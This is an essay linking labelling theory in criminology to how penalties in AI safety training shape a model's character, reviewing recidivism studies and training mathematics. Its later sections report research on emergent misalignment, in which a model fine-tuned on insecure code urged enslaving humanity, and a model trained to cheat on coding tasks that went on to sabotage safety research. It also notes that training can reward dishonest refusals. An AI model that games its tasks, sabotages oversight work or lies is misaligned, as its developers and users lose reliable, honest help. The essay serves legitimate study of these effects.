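# Labelling theory and AI safety training: penalising harmful outputs without giving the model a bad self-image

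## What Becker said about acts and people, and how models are trained not to cause harm

Labelling theory is a body of work in sociology about what happens to people after others publicly class them as deviant. Its central claim is that the label changes how others treat a person and how that person sees themselves, and that these changes can lead to more of the conduct that drew the label. American sociologists developed the idea between the 1930s and the 1960s, and its best-known statement is Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963). Safety training is the part of building an AI system in which developers try to stop it from producing harmful output, largely by making some answers more probable and others less so. A change aimed at one kind of answer can alter the system's behaviour well beyond those answers.

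If someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account and it provides working steps, the developers give that answer a low score in training, which makes it less likely in future. They do not want this to shift the chatbot towards a generally untrustworthy character, so that it also gives dishonest financial advice. Nor do they want it to become so timid that it refuses to help a user who has lost the password to their own account. In the sociologists' terms, the developers want to condemn an act without creating a deviant. Whether these terms describe anything real in a language model is an open question. Answering it requires starting with what the sociologists actually claimed, which differs somewhat from what people tend to remember.

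### Becker's argument

Becker's *Outsiders* starts from the observation that every social group has rules and tries, at least some of the time, to enforce them. When it does, the group may stop seeing the supposed offender as an ordinary member who did something wrong and start seeing an untrustworthy sort of person, an outsider. The accused may reject the rule, or deny that these judges have any right to judge, and so regard the judges as the outsiders. The degree to which people see an offender as an outsider also varies. They treat a traffic offence or a drunken evening as minor, see a thief as rather less like themselves, and regard a murderer as a complete outsider.

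Researchers of the time mostly asked why deviants do what they do. Becker thought this question wrongly assumed that the people picked out by the police and courts shared some trait that everybody else lacked. The Open University's *Howard Becker and the turn to control*, a course text on delinquency, lays out his objection in a two-by-two table. The rows divide people by whether they committed the act, and the columns by whether anyone detected and labelled them. Plenty of people committed the act without being noticed, and some were labelled though they did nothing. Comparing labelled people with unlabelled ones therefore means comparing two groups that each include people who committed the act and people who didn't. The only things the labelled people are certain to share are the label and the experience of receiving it.

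Becker then defines deviance as something groups produce by making rules, applying them to particular people and marking those people as outsiders. In his view, deviance is a consequence of how others respond, "not a quality of the act the person commits", and "the deviant is one to whom that label has successfully been applied".

Becker's main illustration comes from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands in the Pacific. A youth of about sixteen had an affair with his maternal cousin, which broke the islanders' rule against relationships within the clan. People knew, disapproved and did nothing. Then a rejected rival accused him of incest in front of the whole village, and the next morning the youth took his own life. Malinowski found that breaches of the rule were fairly common, and that a discreet couple could expect little more than gossip. The accusation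 did not change what the youth had done. Becker also notes that American police of his day were less likely to take a middle-class boy to the station than a boy from the slums, and that unmarried mothers faced censure that unmarried fathers escaped.

Becker locates deviance in the interaction between a person who commits an act and those who respond to it, not in the act itself or the person's nature. Whether an act is deviant depends, he says, partly on whether it breaks a rule and partly on what other people do about it. He suggests, without insisting, using "rule-breaking behavior" for the conduct and "deviant" only for people whom some part of society has labelled. He did not write that one should condemn the act and not the person, or that the act is deviant while the person is not, though people often cite him for these claims.

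The Open University text says that Becker distinguishes the behaviour from the person, and wording like this may cause some of the confusion. In the distinction it describes, a society decides which kinds of behaviour to prohibit and, separately, which of the people who behave that way to single out. This describes how social control works and includes no advice on how to reprimand anybody.

Becker's later comments fit this reading. In *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders*, Becker (2005) recalled that he and like-minded researchers saw no necessary connection between being called a criminal and anything the person had done. There might be one, but researchers had to check. He wrote that if he revised the book, he would follow a suggestion by the Brazilian anthropologist Gilberto Velho and make it a study of who accuses whom, of what, and under what circumstances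 other people accept the accusation. He also noticed the same process in reverse in the art world, where calling an object "art" adds to its value. This means that praise is a label too, so the theory applies to developers describing their model as honest and kind as much as it applies to a reprimand.

### How one act comes to define a person

Becker does explain how a single act can take over a person's identity. *Labeling Theory*, a survey of the field by Ruth Triplett and Lindsey Upton (2015), sets out the stages of what he called a deviant career. It begins when someone breaks a rule, deliberately or not, and Becker has little interest in why. Then somebody catches the rule-breaker and applies the label. People start to see and treat the person differently, which gives the person reason to revise their self-image. A label such as "criminal" carries so much stigma that it becomes a master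 status, overriding everything else known about the person. A man may be a good mechanic and a patient father, but his neighbours will still think of him first as the one who went to prison. The career is complete when the person joins a group of people with the same label, who offer company and ready-made reasons for continuing to break rules.

Becker credited two predecessors with similar ideas. One of them, Frank Tannenbaum, wrote in 1938 about boys in trouble with their neighbours. By Triplett and Upton's account, the trouble starts as a quarrel over an activity that the boy considers fun and the adults consider bad. As the quarrel drags on, the adults come to see the boy himself as bad. Other parents keep their children away from him. He notices, and in time he comes to share their opinion of him. Tannenbaum called this process the "dramatization of evil" and the singling out of the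 boy "tagging". EBSCO, a reference publisher, quotes his conclusion that tagging ends up evoking "the very traits that are complained of".

In *Social Pathology* (1951), Edwin Lemert distinguished primary from secondary deviance, terms that criminologists still use. Primary deviance covers the initial lapses that nearly everyone commits and can explain away as part of a respectable role. Secondary deviance begins when a person uses deviant behaviour, or a role built on it, as a "means of defense, attack, or adjustment" to the problems that other people's reaction has created. Lemert thought that people move from one to the other gradually, and that the process may stop at any point. An act draws a reaction, further acts draw a stronger one, and if the cycle goes on long enough, the person may embrace the deviant role.

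Lemert's definition does not mention self-image. A former prisoner who goes back to theft because no one will hire him and he needs the money is a secondary deviant whatever he thinks of himself. The theory thus has two mechanisms, which usually operate together in human life. Other people deny the labelled person opportunities, and he comes to accept their judgment of him. The distinction matters here because a model in training has no jobs or similar opportunities to lose, so the first mechanism does not apply to it.

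The advice to condemn the deed and spare the doer comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, whose *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* appeared in 1989, a quarter of a century after *Outsiders*. Braithwaite's *Shame and Modernity* (1993) restates the argument by distinguishing two ways of shaming an offender. Stigmatization makes offenders outcasts by breaking the bonds of respect with them and letting "criminal" become a master status that drives out every other identity. Reintegrative shaming expresses disapproval within a continuing relationship of respect. It concentrates on "the evil of the deed rather than on the offender", and allows for apology, forgiveness and a ceremony that formally ends the person's time as a deviant. On his website, under the heading *shame and pride management*, Braithwaite says the offender should be able to believe that he is a good person who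 has done a bad thing.

Braithwaite contends that crime is low where shaming is both powerful and reintegrative, so none of this is a plea for leniency. He expects rape to be common in societies that fail to convey that it is shameful. He also thinks that when disapproval succeeds, people don't consider the act at all. Most people refrain from murder because it doesn't occur to them as a way of settling a conflict with a colleague, not because they have weighed up the likely sentence. The chatbot's developers would like something similar, a system that doesn't consider breaking into a stranger's email and so doesn't need to calculate its chances of getting caught to avoid doing it.

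The difference between Becker and Braithwaite matters in practice. Many of those who took up labelling theory in the 1960s and 1970s concluded that the authorities should react less. Triplett and Upton mention calls to keep young offenders out of court and out of institutions, and critics who asked how society was supposed to respond to crime at all if every response produced more of it. A developer who drew the same lesson would not penalise the email answer, which would help no one. Braithwaite allows firm disapproval but sets conditions on how it is expressed. Tests of labelling theory on people have supported both sides, but even ideal human evidence would not settle what a respectful penalty is when the thing penalised is a probability.

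### How developers train a model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, a computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, together called θ, that training adjusts.

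Most of a model's training is pre-training. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In symbols, they reduce the sum of −log p_θ(next token | text so far) over the whole collection. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, including a physics lecture or a swindler's letter, because the collection contained both. At this stage, nothing marks out the helpful, law-abiding assistant as the character that should be speaking.

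Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose. The simplest method is imitation training. Developers collect requests and the answers they want, then apply the same arithmetic as in pre-training to the answers. Each example makes similar answers more likely. Plain imitation training has no way to mark an answer as one to avoid. If developers dislike the email instructions, they can leave them out of the collection or show a better answer to the same request, but this may not be enough.

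Reinforcement learning does allow them to mark an answer down. Here the model generates its own answers, and a scorer attaches a number to each. The scorer may be a person, an automatic test, or a second model that developers have trained to predict people's ratings. In its simplest form the change to the weights is

Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x)

where x is the request, y is the answer, r is the score and b is a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same request. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that answer more likely. If the score is above the baseline, the weights move in that direction. If it is below, they move the opposite way and the answer becomes less likely. A penalty, in the sense that matters here, is nothing more than a score below the baseline. It need not even be a negative number.

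The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when a penalty makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. The penalty alone doesn't determine which ones. Suppose the chatbot, when asked about the former partner's email, has a 30% chance of giving the steps, a 40% chance of refusing curtly and a 30% chance of refusing while offering some useful advice about the break-up. Training cuts the chance of giving the steps to 2%. If the other two answers keep their proportions, the curt refusal rises to 56% and the helpful one to 42%. But if the scorer prefers short answers, nearly all of the freed probability could go to the curt refusal.

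The same weights also produce the answers to every other request, so adjusting them after a request about a former partner's email account will have some effect, usually tiny, on answers about tax returns. Developers could never score an answer to every request users will make, so they rely on training carrying over from some requests to others, but they have much less control over how far it carries over.

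Becker's definition fits this procedure well in one respect, because the formula uses the score and not the harm itself. If the scorer mistakenly marks down a harmless explanation of how to recover one's own password, the formula suppresses that explanation as strongly as it would the burglar's version. The wrongly penalised answer corresponds to the falsely accused person in the Open University's table, and a harmful answer that the scorer misses corresponds to the offender who was never caught. A developer who looks only at the scores cannot tell how many errors of either kind there are.

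### The insecure-code experiment

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far the effects of narrow training can spread. They first released it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026 under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, which had already gone through the company's safety training. They fine-tuned it by imitation on about 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with some code and the assistant's reply contains a security vulnerability that it does not mention. The exchanges had nothing to do with violence, politics or the place of AI in the world.

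According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language press summary (2026) of the study, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model also gave answers the researchers classed as misaligned about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and on other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. In this field, "misaligned" describes behaviour at odds with what a system's makers and users want from it.

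They found the effect in several models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. To check whether any further training on code would disturb the earlier safety training, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and the effect did not appear. Nor did it appear in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. They also compared the insecure-code model with "jailbroken" models, which had learned from examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The jailbroken models accepted harmful requests much more readily but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model was therefore producing misaligned content that nobody had asked for, which losing the habit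 of refusing would not explain by itself.

The 20% applies only to questions that the researchers had selected, so it is not the share of all conversations that would go bad. Even on those questions the model behaved acceptably about four times in five, so the broad change was much weaker than the narrow one. The researchers suggest that the broad change happens because training a model to behave badly at one task reinforces that type of behaviour and so encourages it in others. However, Nature Asia's English summary adds that how the behaviour spreads between tasks remains unclear, and the publisher's news release, which Scimex carried in *EXPERT REACTION*, also calls for more work on why it happens.

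A further difficulty for the developers of the email chatbot is that Betley and colleagues made bad answers more likely, while the developers want to make one less likely. The experiment shows that training on a narrow set of answers can change a model's conduct broadly, which is reason enough to take the question seriously. It does not show that penalising a bad answer has any such effect, let alone that the effect would be for the worse.

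### What a penalty does not convey

In every version of labelling theory, the offender learns that others have labelled him. Tannenbaum's boy notices that other children no longer visit him. The Trobriand youth hears the accusation along with everyone else. Becker describes deviance as the product of a transaction between a group and the person it regards as a rule-breaker, which requires both to take part.

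A penalty in training has no such moment. The score is used to calculate changes to the weights, but it never appears in the text that the model processes. The model is not told that its answer about the email account was wrong, let alone that it is the wrong kind of system. After the update, the score is no longer used, and only the slightly changed weights remain. Developers can also put their criticism into words and include it in the training text, but then the model learns from the words rather than the score, which is a different procedure with different risks.

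The other half of the human mechanism is also missing, because nobody shuns the model between updates and it has no livelihood to lose. Lemert's secondary deviance is a way of coping with the problems that other people's reactions create, and the model has no such problems to cope with. If labelling theory applies to safety training at all, it must be through something that functions like a self-image, and the label must reach it without anyone announcing it. This might happen in three ways.

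A model could in effect infer a label from the answers it is trained to give. Pre-training text links kinds of writing with kinds of writer. Code with an undisclosed security hole, for example, is more likely than other code to come from someone careless or malicious. Training a model to write such code could therefore also make it more likely to produce the other things such people write. On this account, Betley and colleagues gave their model a label without stating one. The same reasoning is fairly reassuring about penalties, because marking down the email instructions makes the model less like a writer who would supply them. If this were the only way a model picked up a label, developers would have more reason to worry about bad examples in their imitation data than about low scores.

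Text that describes the model is much closer to what Becker meant by a label. Pre-training data contains a great deal of writing about AI systems, and it may include news reports about an earlier version of the model being trained. Developers also describe the model in published statements of how it should behave and in the instructions that precede a conversation. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot helped a stalker, and the next version of that chatbot trains on the article, that version has received a public accusation in words. Becker's outsiders could be labelled whether or not the accusation against them was true, and the training arithmetic would likewise be the same in either case.

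The remaining route is the motive implied by the answer that replaces the penalised one. Suppose the chatbot now refuses to give the email instructions. It might explain that the account belongs to someone else, who has a right to keep it private. It might say that company policy forbids the topic. Or it might claim not to know how email passwords work, which is false. None of these replies contains the harmful steps, so a scorer who checks only for those will give all three the same mark. Yet the first is what a considerate person would say, the second suggests someone who would help if the policy changed, and the third is a lie. Training that rewards the lie stops the chatbot from helping with the break-in but makes a dishonest answer more likely.

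## Whether labelling people as offenders makes them offend more

People use labelling theory to support two claims. The first is that publicly marking someone as an offender leads to more offending. The second is Braithwaite's claim that condemning the deed while continuing to respect the person leads to less offending. These need separate tests because either could be true without the other. For example, a criminal record might ruin a man's prospects even if the judge spoke to him considerately, and the judge's manner might make no difference to a man who has kept his job and friends.

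### What a felony conviction does

Florida law allows something close to a direct test of whether the label itself leads to more offending. When sentencing someone to probation for a felony, judges there can withhold the formal adjudication of guilt. The person still serves the probation, but keeps their civil rights and can lawfully say that they have no felony conviction. In *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007) compared reconvictions among 95,919 men and women, some formally adjudicated guilty and some not. Those with the formal label were significantly more likely to be reconvicted within two years. The gap was wider for women, white people and those who had reached 30 without a conviction, perhaps because they had the most social standing to lose.

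Comparing labelled and unlabelled defendants can mislead because judges choose whom to label. Suppose the label has no effect, and 1,000 defendants come to court. Half are low-risk people, of whom 10% will reoffend, and half are high-risk people, of whom 30% will. A judge who is good at spotting risk withholds the label from 400 of the low-risk group and 100 of the high-risk group. Of the 500 people spared the label, 70 (14%) reoffend, compared with 130 (26%) of the 500 who receive it. The label therefore appears to nearly double reoffending, although the difference comes entirely from the judge's choices.

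Chiricos and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the offenders and their counties, but they could only use recorded information. A judge also sees things that may not be in the records, such as whether the defendant's employer came to speak for him. In a 1990 study of young people referred to juvenile court, Douglas Smith and Raymond Paternoster had already shown that an apparent labelling effect could disappear once the analysis accounted for how officials selected the cases.

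Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, raise the same objection to the Florida estimates and get round it by using two sudden changes in Harris County, Texas. In 1994 a reform of the state's penal code cut the use of diversion by 24 percentage points for people charged with certain drug and property offences. Diversion here mostly means that the defendant admits guilt and serves a period of supervision, and the court dismisses the case if all goes well. Then in 2007 a ballot measure to expand the jail unexpectedly failed, and the courts at once began diverting low-risk defendants more often, by 18 points. People charged just before and just after each date were much alike, but the courts treated them differently. The size of the effect comes from a simple division:

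effect of diversion = (jump in reoffending at the date) ÷ (jump in diversion at the date)

For example, if diversion fell by 24 percentage points and reconviction rose by 6, the method would yield an estimate that diversion prevents reconviction in 25 of every 100 people whose treatment the change altered.

Among people facing their first felony charge, diversion cut the chance of any further conviction over ten years by about 45% and the total number of further convictions by about 75%. The reductions were similar in the 1994 and 2007 groups. In the 1994 group, diversion also raised the share of people in work in a given quarter by 18 percentage points, or about half, and the benefits lasted at least twenty years. The estimated effect on employment was also positive in the 2007 group, but it was not statistically significant.

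This is a test of labelling, and not merely of leniency, because little besides the label differed between the defendants who received diversion and those who did not. Most of the diverted defendants had admitted the crime, and they served their supervision on much the same terms as people on felony probation. In 1994 the defendants who missed out on diversion mostly received community supervision as well, and the two groups spent equal time behind bars over the first five years. The court had therefore established the deed and imposed a burden for it in both cases, and the main difference was that the diverted group avoided a felony conviction. When Mueller-Smith and Schnepel repeated the analysis on people who already had a felony record, they found no such benefit. That is what one would expect if the record itself causes the harm, since diversion could not keep these people from having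 one.

Diverted defendants may have offended less because they could be sentenced for the original charge if they slipped up, rather than because they avoided a label. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel think this threat is unlikely to explain everything. Successful agreements lasted 2.86 years on average, and the effects continued long after that. People whose cases the court simply dismissed did about as well, though they faced no such threat. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel can't rule out, however, that a few careful years changed how people behaved afterwards.

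In a more recent study, *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025) used the near-random assignment of Virginia felony cases to judges, some of whom convict more readily than others. They found that conviction without a prison or jail sentence led to a large and lasting rise in recidivism compared with dismissal. Adding incarceration to a conviction reduced recidivism only in the first year or so, while many of those sentenced were locked up. Because their tests rejected an assumption of the standard method, they also tried a different method, which gave similar results, though the first-year estimates were smaller and less precise.

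The Virginia results don't show whether the rise in recidivism came from more crime, harsher treatment of the same amount of crime, or both. Humphries and colleagues measured recidivism by new charges, convictions and sentences, which are all decisions by officials. A prosecutor may be more willing to pursue someone with a recent conviction, and a judge more willing to imprison them. Humphries and colleagues found no evidence favouring either explanation. Becker's objection to relying on official lists of offenders applies here too.

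In Texas, at least, much of the effect seems to come from how employers treat people with criminal records, which doesn't require a change in anyone's self-image. The diverted defendants' gains in employment came largely from industries less open to people with records.

### Trials with young offenders

Random assignment removes the selection problem, and researchers have run many randomised trials in juvenile justice. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviews 29 trials involving 7,304 people aged 17 or under. Each trial assigned them, at random or by a near equivalent such as taking alternate cases, either to the formal juvenile system or to an alternative such as counselling, a programme of services, or release. All but two of the trials were in the United States, and about three-quarters dated from before 1990.

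Twenty-seven trials recorded how many young people got into trouble again. Petrosino and colleagues report the difference between the groups in standard deviations (*d*), and a negative figure means that formal processing led to more crime. At the first follow-up, after ten or eleven months on average, *d* was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.02), so chance could account for it. At the longest follow-up, it was −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.04). This is a small effect. If half of the diverted group reoffended, roughly 57% of the processed group would. Seven trials that counted offences per person found a somewhat larger effect, −0.23.

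Formal processing plainly did not work as a deterrent on average, but it is less clear that labelling was to blame. If being formally classed as a delinquent did the harm, children who went to court should have done clearly worse than children who were simply released, but *d* for that comparison was only −0.04. When the alternative was a programme of services, *d* was −0.16. Neither figure is statistically significant, but much of the average may reflect the good that some programmes did. Researchers at Michigan State University, who had developed one such programme, ran 12 of the trials, and theirs averaged −0.20, against −0.03 in the others.

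Petrosino and colleagues consider labelling a possible mechanism, along with the chance that processing puts children in contact with more delinquent peers. Extra police attention is another possible explanation. In five trials that asked the young people about their own offending, the processed group also reported more (*d* = −0.15). This is some evidence against the idea that police were merely watching them more closely, but the interval again includes zero.

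The most awkward result for labelling theory concerns prior records, which Petrosino and colleagues could rate in 22 trials.

| Prior record of the young people in the trial | Trials | *d* (negative = processing led to more crime) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.31 | −0.11 to 0.73 |
| Low (a third or fewer had one) | 9 | −0.06 | −0.31 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 2 | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.12 |
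| High (over two-thirds had one) | 8 | −0.29 | −0.54 to −0.03 |

First-time offenders in these trials seem, if anything, to have benefited from going through the system, while processing backfired with those who already had a record. This is the reverse of the Texas pattern, and of the simplest version of the theory, in which the label should do most harm to a child who has never had one. The difference is too uncertain to rely on, because the top row contains only three trials and Petrosino and colleagues warn that so many subgroup comparisons will produce some differences by chance. The two bodies of evidence also concern different kinds of label. An adult felony conviction can keep someone out of a job decades later, while a juvenile petition for shoplifting probably does less damage to a person's prospects. But the trials are compatible with the old-fashioned view that a first encounter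 with the law can frighten people into behaving.

### The critics and Becker's reply

That view was central to the attack on labelling theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Criminologists who believed in deterrence pointed out that punishment is supposed to make people less likely to offend again, and sometimes does. Charles Tittle compared the two predictions in *Deterrents or Labeling?* (1975) and treated the choice between them as an empirical question. Walter Gove, who edited *The Labelling of Deviance* in the same year, argued that officials mostly label people because of how they have behaved, so the label is more often a result of deviance than its cause.

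Other critics objected that the theory couldn't explain first offences, since somebody must do something, or at least seem to, before anyone reacts. It also can't explain people who go on offending for years without getting caught. As early as 1968, Ronald Akers had mocked the literature for giving the impression that people mind their own business until society comes along and labels them.

Becker replied in *Labelling Theory Reconsidered*, a chapter he added to *Outsiders* in 1973. He conceded most of the point about first offences, saying he had never tried to explain them. He wrote that it would be foolish to suppose that armed robbers rob people simply because somebody has called them robbers. He had wanted the field to study the people who make and enforce rules as well as those who break them. He thought "theory" too grand a word for this and preferred to call it an interactionist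 approach to deviance.

He still claimed that labels can have effects. He argued that a label may put a person in circumstances that make an ordinary life harder to carry on. For example, a prison record may keep someone out of lawful work and so make unlawful work more attractive. Research on particular cases is needed to establish how often this happens. Nearly half a century later, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found a very similar effect in the Texas employment records.

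The reply is fair, but if labels increase offending only some of the time, the theory does not predict when they will. Paternoster and LeeAnn Iovanni tried to fix this in 1989. They argued that critics had been testing a crude version of the theory, in which any sanction leads straight to more crime, and that a proper test would measure the steps in between: lost opportunities, a changed self-image and new friends. Most of the studies above measure only the label and later offending, so a fairly strong result about felony records reveals little about self-image.

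### Condemning the deed and sparing the person

The Reintegrative Shaming Experiments, which began in Canberra in the mid-1990s, tested Braithwaite's ideas unusually directly. Researchers randomly assigned almost 1,300 offenders to either court or a conference. At a conference, the offender meets with family and supporters, and with the victim if there is one, to discuss what happened and agree on how to put it right. The meeting is meant to make the harm vivid while surrounding the offender with people who still care about him. The four experiments covered violence by young people, drink-driving, juvenile property crime, and juvenile shoplifting.

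The results differed by offence. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Reintegrative shaming of violence, drink-driving and property crime*, young violent offenders sent to a conference later committed 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders than those sent to court. Drink-drivers sent to a conference did slightly worse than those sent to court, committing about four more offences a year per 100. The two property crime experiments showed no difference in reoffending rates.

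The measures behind "no difference" disagree somewhat, so someone who picked a single one could report that conferences had failed badly or that they had modestly succeeded. Petrosino and colleagues included both juvenile property experiments in their review, and in one of them a markedly smaller share of young people reoffended after court (*d* = 0.65). In the same experiment, the number of offences per person hardly differed, and the young people who had gone to court reported slightly more offending themselves (*d* = −0.23), a difference that could be due to chance.

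We can only guess why conferences worked for violence but not for drink-driving. A drink-driver stopped at a roadside breath test usually has no victim to face, which may make a conference less effective. Besides taking a different attitude to the offender, a conference is longer than a court hearing, involves different people, and ends in an agreement instead of a sentence. The success with violence therefore can't be attributed specifically to distinguishing the deed from the doer.

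Tyler, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism*, tried to get closer to that distinction by following the drink-drivers for longer. Assignment to a conference had no direct effect on later recidivism. Yet offenders who had experienced reintegrative shaming and fair treatment came to regard the law as more legitimate and reoffended less, whether they had gone to court or to a conference. This suggests that a respectful magistrate can do what a conference is supposed to do, but the study can't establish that, because it randomised only where drivers were sent and not how respected they felt. Drivers who already thought well of the law may have been more inclined to describe their treatment as fair, and less likely to drink and drive again however they were treated.

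*Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism* (Kamins and Dweck, 1999) offers a cleaner comparison of wording, in much younger subjects. In the study, 67 children aged five and six acted out tasks in which something went wrong, such as building a messy tower of blocks. After each task, some children heard disapproval of themselves as a whole, some heard what was wrong with the result, and some heard that they might think of another way to do it. All of them then acted out a further setback. Children who had been criticised as a person rated themselves lower, felt worse and were less inclined to keep trying than those who had heard about their method. They were also more likely to believe that badness lasts and that a single failure is enough to reveal it.

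That belief resembles a small-scale master status, and here the wording alone produced it. In a second study, with 64 children who acted out successes, praise for the person left them more vulnerable to a later setback than praise for the process did. So a kind label did not protect them. A child who has learned that doing well makes her a good girl can infer that doing badly makes her a bad one.

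However, Kamins and Dweck studied discouragement rather than offending, and a child who gives up on blocks has not broken any rule. Nobody followed these children to see whether the effect lasted until the next day, let alone into adolescence. The experiment supports Braithwaite's advice on how to speak to someone who has failed, but it doesn't test his claim that speaking this way reduces crime.

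### Cheaters and prisoners

*When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (Bryan, Adams and Monin, 2013) found that warning people against being a cheater prevented cheating better than warning them against cheating, which suggests that criticism of the person is not always the worse choice. Adults were given a chance to claim money they had not earned, in situations where no one could catch them. Some had first read instructions such as "please don't cheat", and others "please don't be a cheater". The first group claimed more than they were due, while the second showed no sign of having cheated. This held both face to face and online, where participants were alone.

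In a 2012 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Monin attributes the result to people wanting to avoid an identity they disliked. He had suspected that an earlier finding, that asking people to "be a voter" raised turnout more than asking them to vote, might come from priming, the supposed tendency of a word to nudge people towards whatever it describes. If priming were the cause, the word "cheater" should have made people cheat more, but it made them cheat less.

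Psychologists have had to abandon many findings of this sort, so the replications matter. FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists two follow-ups and counts both as successes. Guo and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original result in their first experiment. Savir and Gamliel (2018) ran five experiments, and their pooled results showed only a small advantage for the wording about the self, according to a related entry, FORRT's *When cheating would make you 'a cheater'*. A related and far more famous finding, that reminding people of moral rules stops them cheating, has replicated much less well. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People* cites 19 replications with 4,674 participants, in which people given a moral reminder claimed 0.11 *more* solved puzzles than the others, a difference well within chance. The effect of the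 word "cheater" is therefore probably real but modest.

In *Bad Boys*, Cohn, Maréchal and Noll (2015) tested whether reminding prisoners of their criminal past makes them less honest. They asked 182 inmates of a maximum-security prison to toss coins in private and report the results, with money depending on the answers. No one could tell whether a particular man had lied, but too many winning tosses across a group meant that some had. Beforehand, the researchers asked some of the inmates about their convictions and the rest about harmless matters. The men reminded of their criminal past cheated more. Crime-related reminders made no difference to the honesty of ordinary citizens. Inmates who cheated more had also broken more prison rules, so the coin task seems to reflect how they behaved outside the experiment.

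This is the most direct evidence that a label can affect conduct by changing how people think of themselves, because nobody had a chance to treat the men differently, such as by refusing them a job, between the question and the coin toss. It does not show that the label made them criminals originally. The researchers also did not insult the men, since asking about their convictions only reminded them of something they already knew.

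The results of the cheating experiments and the prison experiment would be consistent if a label's effect depends on whether the person can still avoid it. Someone who has not yet cheated can avoid being a cheater by staying honest, so the word gives them a reason to do so. An inmate already has a conviction, and one more lie about a coin won't change that. The children in Kamins and Dweck's study were in a similar position, because they were criticised after the tower had already gone wrong. No one has tested this explanation by giving the same people the same label before and after an act, and the studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

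These findings suggest hypotheses for designers of safety training, but no rules. Timing may matter. Telling a model in advance that a trustworthy assistant does not help people break into email accounts is closer to "don't be a cheater", while training it on text that calls it a system that helped a stalker is closer to asking an inmate about his conviction. Wording may matter too, including the wording of praise, so it would be worth comparing the effects of criticising an answer with those of criticising the model that gave it. Who hears the label may also matter. The strongest human evidence, from felony records, depends on employers and officials who act on the label, so it has little bearing on a model. The weaker evidence about what people do when they have a label in mind is more relevant, but it comes from adults and children who already had some idea of who they were before the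 experiment.

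## The view that a harmful output teaches the model what character it has

Unlike the children and prisoners in those experiments, a language model that has only been pre-trained has no settled idea of who it is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases an account of training on this fact, one closer to labelling theory than rival accounts are. On this account, each answer that developers train a model to give is evidence about what sort of character is giving it.

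### Who would say such a thing?

To predict text well, a model has to learn how different people behave. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to write in this way. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. When a user types a question, the model writes the Assistant's reply, much as a novelist writes dialogue. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute beliefs and aims to the Assistant, but they are wary of attributing them to the model itself. They credit the general idea to several earlier writers.

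On this account, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. The Assistant should become more like that character, including in ways the example did not cover. Training on code with hidden security holes should therefore make the model somewhat malicious in other areas. The reasoning also covers changes with no moral content. Researchers who trained a model to use archaic names for birds found that it also put the number of American states at 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might have. Anthropic, which published the account, also applies it to its own finding that training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research.

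The neighbours in Becker's example reason in much the same way when they learn that a man has been to prison and conclude that he is generally untrustworthy. They can be wrong about him, but the model can't be wrong about the Assistant in this way, because the Assistant has no character apart from the one the model writes. Training that leads the model to write the Assistant as a crook therefore makes it one.

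Labels stated in words can also shape a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

### The inference in numbers

The reasoning is easier to follow with figures, all of them invented here. Suppose the Assistant can be only one of two characters, malicious or good, and the model starts with a weight of 1% on "malicious". Asked for ordinary code, the malicious character leaves a security hole half the time. The good one does so 1% of the time, through carelessness. Developers now train the model on one example of insecure code that nobody requested. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

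new weight on "malicious" = (0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

A single example raises the weight from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. The size of the jump depends on how much more often the malicious character leaves such holes than a good programmer does, not on how much harm the holes cause. If good programmers left them a quarter of the time, the first example would raise the weight only to 2%.

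The other two cases use the same formula.

| What training teaches about the Assistant | How often the malicious character does this | How often the good character does this | Weight on "malicious", starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes insecure code that nobody requested | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| It writes insecure code when the user requests it | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| It does not write insecure code unasked | 50% | 99% | 0.5% |

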